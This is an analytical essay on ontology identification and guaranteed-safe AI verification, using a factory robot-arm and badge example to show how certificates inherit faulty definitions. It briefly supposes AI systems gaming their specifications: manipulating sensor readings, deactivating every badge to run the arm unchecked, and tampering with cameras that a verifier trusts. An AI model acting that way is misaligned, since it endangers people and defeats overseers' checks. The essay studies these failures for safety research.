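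Christiano and colleagues also limit the task to questions with clear answers. Suppose a system represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the system should say yes, even though its world model contains no lasting objects. If somebody has swapped the chair for a copy, it would be clearly wrong to say that nothing has happened to the original chair. They set aside borderline cases, such as whether an object that a machine assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry.

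Later experiments give some reason for optimism about unknown representations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites Mallen and Belrose (2024), who recovered correct answers from language models' internal activity even when the models' outputs were wrong. But researchers can recognise such a success only if they know the correct answers, and the reporter matters most where people can't check its answers.

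### Automated ontology identification

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay written in response to Christiano and colleagues, argues that a fully reliable translation method would be suspiciously powerful. The method would take a predictor and a set of easy cases that people have answered correctly, and produce a reporter with two properties. It would be conservative, which means that it never answers yes when the truth is no. It would also be helpful, which means that it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. The argument is as follows:

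1. Start with the easy cases and use the method to produce a reporter.
2. The reporter answers yes in some new case. Because it is conservative, this answer is correct.
3. Add the new case to the easy ones and repeat, training new predictors as necessary.
4. If suitable predictors are always available, the process can stop only when it has found every case in which the answer is yes.
5. A limited set of human answers would therefore determine how a concept applies everywhere, even in situations so strange that people would have to revise the concept.
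6. How people revise a concept depends on what they value, and the easy cases contained no information about that.

In an example from the discussion below the essay, a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, so the dog may seem healthy, but it starves because its body cannot use ordinary food. Mirroring a diamond does no harm. A program would apparently need to know why people care about dogs and diamonds before it could tell that this change requires reconsidering "healthy" but not "diamond".

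The essay concludes that the method is probably impossible but does not prove it. A commenter found a gap in step 4. Suppose the task is to decide whether essays are about astrology, and each new reporter can handle essays with one more blank space at the end. The reporters would then improve forever without ever reaching a difficult essay. A co-author accepted that the method might have to solve a fixed share of the remaining cases each time.

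The same commenter gave a shorter argument for the essay's conclusion. Two possible meanings of a question can give the same answer in every easy case but different answers in a new one, so a reporter that must never wrongly say yes has to say no in the new case. The author replied that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary machine learning, yet programs do learn to tell cats from dogs. That reply is weak because an ordinary classifier isn't guaranteed to avoid mistakes.

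The most damaging objection is to step 5, which assumes that the true concept has an answer for every case. If a machine takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, there may be no fact about whether the same diamond is in the vault. A reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a system looking for a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe would then choose a different plan. According to a further comment, the essay first excludes ambiguous cases but then relies on them for its conclusion. Without them, the process would produce only a reporter that answers every clear question correctly, which is what Christiano and colleagues want.

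The objection removes the apparent paradox, but a reporter would still have to recognise ambiguous cases. For example, someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy without hesitation.

### What counts as the problem

These accounts differ in their details, but their examples share four features:

1. **The goal concerns things outside the system.** De Blanc notes that a goal defined by sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same when the world model changes. Such a goal gives the system a reason to manipulate the readings.
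2. **The system's world model uses a different vocabulary from the goal.** The system may have learned another vocabulary from the start, like the SmartVault's predictor, or changed its vocabulary later, like the agent in the corridor.
3. **Several translations fit everything people can check, and they disagree about a case that matters.** The corridor agent's original goal has only one plausible translation, but the goal of standing on the third square has two.
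4. **The system relies on a translation that nobody is in a position to correct.** Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, observes that programmers have so far avoided the problem by changing systems by hand. It becomes more pressing as systems learn things their designers did not foresee and act with less supervision.

The faulty definition of JuvenileTrial lacks the second feature. Its axiom and comment both use the vocabulary of trials, defendants and minors, so a better axiom in the same vocabulary fixes the error.

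A critic in the comments on the Arbital article argues that the problem is largely an artifact of the diamond example, which encourages programmers to write the goal directly into one world model. An agent that had learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could reuse the same learning method after its model of physics changed. This is a good reply to the classical atoms example, but it is less convincing for the SmartVault, where the learning method itself may produce the wrong meaning. The critic also accepts that getting agents to pursue things in the world is a real problem.

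Pärnpuu argues that the name covers several problems of different difficulty, which need different solutions:

| Kind of change | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A law that links each old term to a new one |
| Multiple realizability | Different patterns of brain activity all count as pain | More evidence, and sometimes a theory of why the patterns belong together |
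| Incommensurability | "Mass" changes its meaning between Newton and Einstein | An understanding of both theories |
| Environmental context | An agent that provides services in a city learns how large the universe is | Simulations of whether the change makes the original goal easier to achieve |
| Social context | People with artificial organs no longer fit a biological definition of "human" | Evidence from how people speak and behave |

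Pärnpuu allows that a single theory may eventually cover all five, and that real cases often combine them. The first three fit the four features well, since the system has to express an old goal in new terms. The last two fit less well. The city agent can still represent every street and passenger it was built to serve, but their importance now seems tiny beside the rest of the universe. In the last row, the world model may stay the same while people change what they mean by "human", so the system has to follow that change.

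## What a safety proof inherits from a drafted ontology

A safety verifier checks proofs about formal terms. If a language model drafted the ontology that defines those terms, the proofs inherit its definitions, including the wrong ones. This matters most when the whole case for an AI system's safety rests on a formal world model.

### The guaranteed-safe design

Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of such designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each design has a mathematical world model and a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

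Dalrymple also writes under the name davidad. An early sketch by davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), is now largely outdated, as its author acknowledges, but it gives more detail about how people would build and check the world model. It uses many models at once, in the hope that at least one of them is close to reality. For a controller π, a certificate of this kind establishes that:

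P_m(π causes an unacceptable outcome) ≤ ε, for every model m in the set M

Here P_m is the probability according to model m, and ε is a small number such as one in a million. The certificate gives only a bound because nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence can't cause a catastrophe, as davidad explains in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). An untrusted AI system can search for the proof, as long as a trusted program checks it.

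The world model need not be an OWL ontology, and may contain other things, such as differential equations or random processes. But if the specification mentions people, it needs a definition of what counts as a person, and a language model could draft that definition just as it could the courthouse axioms.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme based on these ideas, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

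The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, which made training specialised ones less useful. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into tools for modelling and verification. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall.

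A firewall's specification can mostly use computing terms, which are easier to define exactly than "person" or "harm". But Ammann plans to extend the tools to power grids, medical devices and robots that work near people, where definitions of such terms will matter.

### Checking the world model

In davidad's 2022 sketch, AI systems called modellers draft the world model, while people review it and give feedback in ordinary language. Other AI systems, called elicitors, help people write a specification of what they want in the model's formal language. Some modellers look for event sequences that the model allows but people would find surprising, and some elicitors look for sequences that satisfy the specification but people would strongly disapprove of. This resembles inspecting generated models of an ontology, except that the AI systems select the cases most likely to reveal a mistake.

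The sketch warns that reading a language model's explanation of the formal text cannot replace understanding the text, since the explanation may be untrue. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), expect people to verify the world model line by line, but note that experts in chemistry or medicine may struggle with its mathematics. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory of uncertainty that the plan uses, told them that only three people fully understood the main series of articles on that theory.

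Ammann similarly says that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit. ARIA is funding research on tools that would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also wants monitors that compare observations with the world model while a system runs.

Critics doubt that the three-part design makes the problem much easier. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular library for testing software, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

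Moving the problem can still help if the new version is easier to check. In the 2023 list, davidad hopes that people who could never check an AI system's whole plan could check the ontology and specification behind it, because scientific principles are much simpler than engineering blueprints. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on which mistakes remain in the ontology after the proof succeeds.

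### The robot arm and the badge

Suppose a factory has a robot arm in a fenced cell, with the safety rule that the arm stops whenever a Person is in the cell. A language model drafts the ontology and gives the class Person the comment "a human being". But the axiom is:

Person ≡ ∃wears.ActiveBadge

This defines a person as anything that wears an active badge. A sensor detects badges in the cell, and the controller stops the arm whenever the sensor detects one. To keep the example simple, suppose that the sensor never misses an active badge and that the arm stops immediately. The proof is short:

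1. Suppose that a Person is in the cell.
2. By the definition, this Person wears an active badge.
3. The sensor detects every active badge in the cell.
4. The controller stops the arm whenever the sensor detects a badge.
5. The arm therefore stops.

The proof is valid, so the verifier issues a certificate. During the next month, 47 employees with active badges and 3 visitors without badges enter the cell. The certificate covers only the employees. The visitors are not Persons in the formal sense, so the arm can keep moving beside them without breaking the rule.

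The proof depends on the faulty definition. If Person meant a human being, nothing would connect persons with badges, step 2 would fail, and the verifier would refuse the certificate. A system that had a language model revise the ontology until the proof succeeded could therefore produce this definition.

The drafter could instead define Person as a human being and add "every human being in the cell wears an active badge" as a separate assumption. The same proof would work, and the assumption would still be false for the visitors. But a safety engineer would be more likely to notice the error in a list of assumptions than in a definition.

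Recording a visitor in the ontology might not reveal the mistake either. If a receptionist enters that Vera, a visitor, is a Person, the reasoner infers that she wears an active badge, just as it inferred that Ana presides over some trial. It finds a contradiction only if the receptionist also enters that Vera has no badge.

The gap can be far larger than the risk that the certificate bounds. Suppose the sensor is slightly unreliable, and the certificate limits the chance that the arm moves beside a Person to ε = 1/1,000,000 for each entry. Let q be the chance that it moves beside a visitor without a badge. The average risk for the 50 people is then at most:

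(47/50) × ε + (3/50) × q

If the arm always keeps moving when a visitor enters, q is 1 and the bound is about 6%, or 60,000 times the certified figure. A sensor a thousand times more reliable would barely change the bound, because almost all of the risk comes from the people the definition leaves out.

### Testing the argument

The badge example illustrates a general argument:

1. The proof concerns the formal terms.
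2. A guarantee about the real world requires those terms to pick out the intended things.
3. The ontology's consistency does not show that they do.
4. The guarantee therefore rests on a further check.

**The proof concerns the formal terms.** By the renaming argument, every step is still valid if we replace Person with C1 throughout the ontology, the rule and the proof.

Proofs about programs have held up in practice. Ammann cites a US defence project in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Those proofs also concerned formal terms, but engineers can make a computer match its formal description very closely because they build the processor to carry out the instructions in the model. They can't do this with the visitors that a definition of Person is meant to describe.

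A real-world guarantee does not always require the terms to pick out exactly the intended things. For this rule, it is enough that every human being in the cell counts as a Person. Suppose the ontology counted everything heavier than two kilograms as a Person, and the cell had a reliable pressure-sensitive floor. The definition would be absurd, since it would include boxes, but the arm would stop for all 50 people.

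Proponents of the design rely on approximations like this. Kolly and Segerie report an example from Dalrymple in which people protect their hearing, without needing to understand music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The specification leaves out almost everything about music and still prevents hearing damage.

Whether it is safer to define a term too broadly or too narrowly depends on where the term occurs in a rule. In "if a Person is in the cell, the arm is stopped", defining Person too broadly is safe, but defining "stopped" too broadly is dangerous. If "stopped" meant that the arm had received a stop command, an arm that was still slowing down would satisfy the rule.

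Two rules can also require opposite approximations of the same term. Suppose a second rule allows the arm to restart only after a Person presses a button. Counting boxes as Persons was harmless in the first rule, but now a box that falls against the button can restart the arm. Because a broad definition is safe for the stopping rule but the restart rule needs a narrow one, the ontology needs two classes, or a definition accurate enough for both rules.

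The second premise should therefore require only that the terms be accurate enough, in the right direction, for each rule that uses them. The badge definition fails this weaker requirement because it excludes the visitors.

Some critics think even the weaker requirement often cannot be met. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that engineers could not collect accurate enough data about initial conditions anyway. In a comment on the post, a defender of verification replies that physicists do have a complete formal account of the fundamental laws behind everyday life. But even a complete list of particles and forces would not include the term "person". davidad acknowledges that the difficulty lies mostly in connecting human concepts to the physical mechanisms an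 AI system can affect.

For some concepts, nobody knows enough to write a correct formal definition. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans, and objects that this would take centuries of progress in biology. A factory engineer can repair the definition of Person in an afternoon, but no reviewer could define "DNA that is safe for humans". Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete.

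**Consistency does not show that the terms fit.** The badge axiom is consistent, and so are many false ones. But if the ontology also contains observations, a bad fit can show up as an inconsistency. Suppose a camera system that doesn't rely on badges reports human beings in the cell, and another axiom states that every human being is a Person. When the camera reports a human being and the badge sensor detects nothing, the records contradict the ontology. ARIA's proposed monitors could catch the mistake this way, although perhaps only after a visitor has entered.

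The monitor would miss the mistake if the camera recorded visitors as unidentified objects, because the ontology permits objects that aren't Persons. It would also miss the mistake in a month without visitors. Finding no contradictions therefore means little unless the observations include the cases that matter and describe them in independent terms.

Ammann suggests that for some scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the economy, the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". That may be sensible where scientists disagree about causes and nobody can certify a single model as correct. But if consistency here means only that the parts of a model do not contradict each other, verifying it would not support a guarantee about an actual epidemic.

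The premises prove only that the guarantee depends on the terms fitting the world well enough. They could fit without anyone checking. If the factory happened to receive no visitors, for example, the arm would stop for everyone who entered. But the guarantee would fail on the first open day, and without a check nobody would have good reason to rely on it.

The factory could also leave its ontology unchanged, issue a badge to every visitor and install a gate that opens only for active badges, one person at a time. The axiom still wouldn't express what "person" means, but everyone in the cell would satisfy it. The comment in defence of verification similarly argues that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Young also favours physical limits on what a system can do. A switch that cuts the arm's power when the gate opens would protect visitors without classifying them. Someone would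 then have to confirm that the gate and the switch work, but that is much easier than deciding what counts as a person.

The Siemens study uses the same division of work. Goyal and colleagues write that every deployed axiom "carries a formal proof of consistency", but they rely on a human expert to confirm that the axioms express the intended rules. As with other tests of meaning, this check works best if the expert is independent of the drafting model.

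### Does the verifier face the ontology identification problem?

A safety proof may inherit semantic errors from the ontology it uses. The verifier relies on "Person" referring to people, which the proof cannot guarantee. An Arbital article warns against building in an ontology on the assumption that people already know what the world is ultimately made of. If a mistake about this could be catastrophic, it advises designers to at least mark the assumption prominently. The article doesn't discuss verifiers, but a certificate that holds only relative to a world model depends on assumptions of this kind.

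However, neither the badge error nor the faulty definition of juvenile trials involved translating between vocabularies. New physics doesn't threaten the factory either. According to Kolly and Segerie, the world model needs to go no deeper than quantum chemistry, and davidad expects physical phenomena at the relevant levels to stay the same even if AI changes the world dramatically.

A second answer is that the badge error is an ordinary specification error, because the axioms are fixed and people can read them. In a 2023 list, davidad comes close to this answer, hoping that people can check the ontology and specification but not claiming that the ontology identification problem disappears. The second answer seems right for the small factory ontology. An engineer who reads the definition and remembers the visitors can correct it in one line, whereas nobody can read an AI system's internal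 representation of a diamond this way.

Readable axioms address part of the original problem. Arbital suggests that a solution may require an agent to consider only hypotheses that people can interpret, and a world model that people write or review would meet that condition. The 2022 sketch describes this approach as much more plausible than extracting knowledge from a system that has learned everything in its own way.

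The second answer becomes weaker as the ontology grows. The sketch cites Google's software as an encouraging precedent, because at least three people have reviewed each of its billions of lines. That is good evidence that organisations can review text on this scale, but weaker evidence that reviewers will catch rare errors of meaning. If a world model has a million axioms, 1% of them are wrong about the world, and reviewers find 95% of the errors, 500 errors will remain.

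Many of the 500 might be harmless if the controller ignored them, but a powerful search for profitable plans may find the ones that can cause harm. Suppose the factory asks an AI system to maximise production while obeying the stopping rule, and its available actions include managing the badges. It could deactivate all the badges at the start of each shift. Nobody would then count as a Person, so the arm could run all day without breaking the rule. The certificate, which had failed to cover 3 people in 50, would now cover none of the 50.

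One partial defence on the 2023 list is to penalise plans that make the world differ from how it would have been if no powerful AI system had acted. This could discourage the system from deactivating badges, but it would not protect visitors who never had a badge.

Generated cases may also fail to reveal that the draft omits visitors. The draft's only class for human beings is Person, which requires a badge, so the world model cannot describe someone without a badge as human. A program could generate a case in which something that is not a Person stands beside the moving arm, but a reviewer might take it for a box because the vocabulary cannot distinguish the two. The vocabulary that could not distinguish the hanging block from the resting one had the same problem. A more detailed simulation that included body shape or temperature might let the reviewer recognise the visitor, which is a good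 argument for davidad's proposal to connect high-level terms to detailed physical models.

The third answer is that the verifier faces part of the ontology identification problem, because sensor data and learned concepts still have to be matched to the formal terms. The 2022 sketch partly supports this, noting that research on its readable world model overlaps with research on eliciting latent knowledge, including work on finding gaps between human and machine-learned vocabularies.

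Suppose the factory replaces the badge definition with a correct one and installs a camera with a neural network that detects people. The certificate now needs an assumption about the network, such as:

P(detector reports a Person | a human being is in the cell) ≥ 0.999

People can read this assumption but not what the network has learned. If every training image of a person shows an employee standing in a bright safety vest, the network might have learned to detect people, vests or upright figures. Any of the three would pass tests on similar images, but a detector of vests or upright figures would miss a visitor in a dark coat who kneels to pick something up.

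This is the problem of the two reporters in the SmartVault, with lower stakes and easier tests. Engineers can test the detector on visitors in different clothes, but they cannot test every situation, and the network's own categories may not match the ones they think of testing. A University of York group that works on the safety of autonomous systems makes the related point that learned world models can be very good at prediction, but their designers don't usually make them represent safety-relevant meanings explicitly.

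The sketch assigns this task to many "state estimators", programs that work out the state of the world from sensor data. Combining several makes the system more robust, but five detectors trained on pictures of employees in vests may all miss the kneeling visitor.

According to the sketch, checking a plan against the whole world model is also enough to rule out tampering with sensors. This is true only of tampering the model can represent. The verifier can reject plans that cover a camera if the model describes what covering it does, but it may certify such a plan if the model treats the camera's report as always correct.

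Changes in vocabulary also cause part of the problem. According to the sketch, people will have to "rebase" (a term from version control) their stated preferences when the world model changes. Kolly and Segerie explain that people may need to rewrite old requirements when the model gains new concepts.

Suppose the factory's first world model gives each person a single position, at the centre of the body, and a later version tracks hands, arms and heads separately. Under the old rule, the robot arm must stop when a Person is in the cell. A visitor stands outside the fence and reaches in. If the software translates "in the cell" using the centre of the body, it preserves the old rule exactly, and the robot arm keeps moving near the visitor's hand. If it uses "any part of the body is in the cell", the robot arm stops. The two translations give the same result for anyone completely inside or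 completely outside the cell.

Ammann wants the new tools to identify the constraint behind any conflict between two versions of a model. Here there may be no conflict, because both translations are consistent. An engineer can easily choose the second one because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Arbital observes that such choices can also depend on values. When people think of a person as a collection of mental abilities rather than as a whole, they have to decide how much a chimpanzee's abilities matter, which the old category did not settle.

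The factory differs from Arbital's diamond maximizer because people can still correct the translation. The 2023 list proposes a time limit to preserve this, after which the system shuts down and people can revise the specification. This works only if they notice the change and understand the new vocabulary. ARIA intends its tools mainly for AI agents, which would store models as structured data and revise them much faster than people could alone. If the agents introduced concepts with no ordinary English equivalent, reviewers would have to ask other AI systems what the new terms meant, and would need a way to check the answers.

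The third answer therefore fits the guaranteed-safe design best. A wrong definition in readable axioms is a specification error that people can correct in the same vocabulary. If the certificate depends on a learned detector or an automatic translation between vocabularies, the verifier takes on part of the ontology identification problem, and that part grows as people lose the ability to check the result. According to the sketch, if one of its main hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the plan will fail harmlessly. That is plausible when the verifier cannot find a proof, but less so for the hypothesis that people can fully understand the world model. People can believe they understand a definition and be wrong, and the verifier will still issue the certificate.
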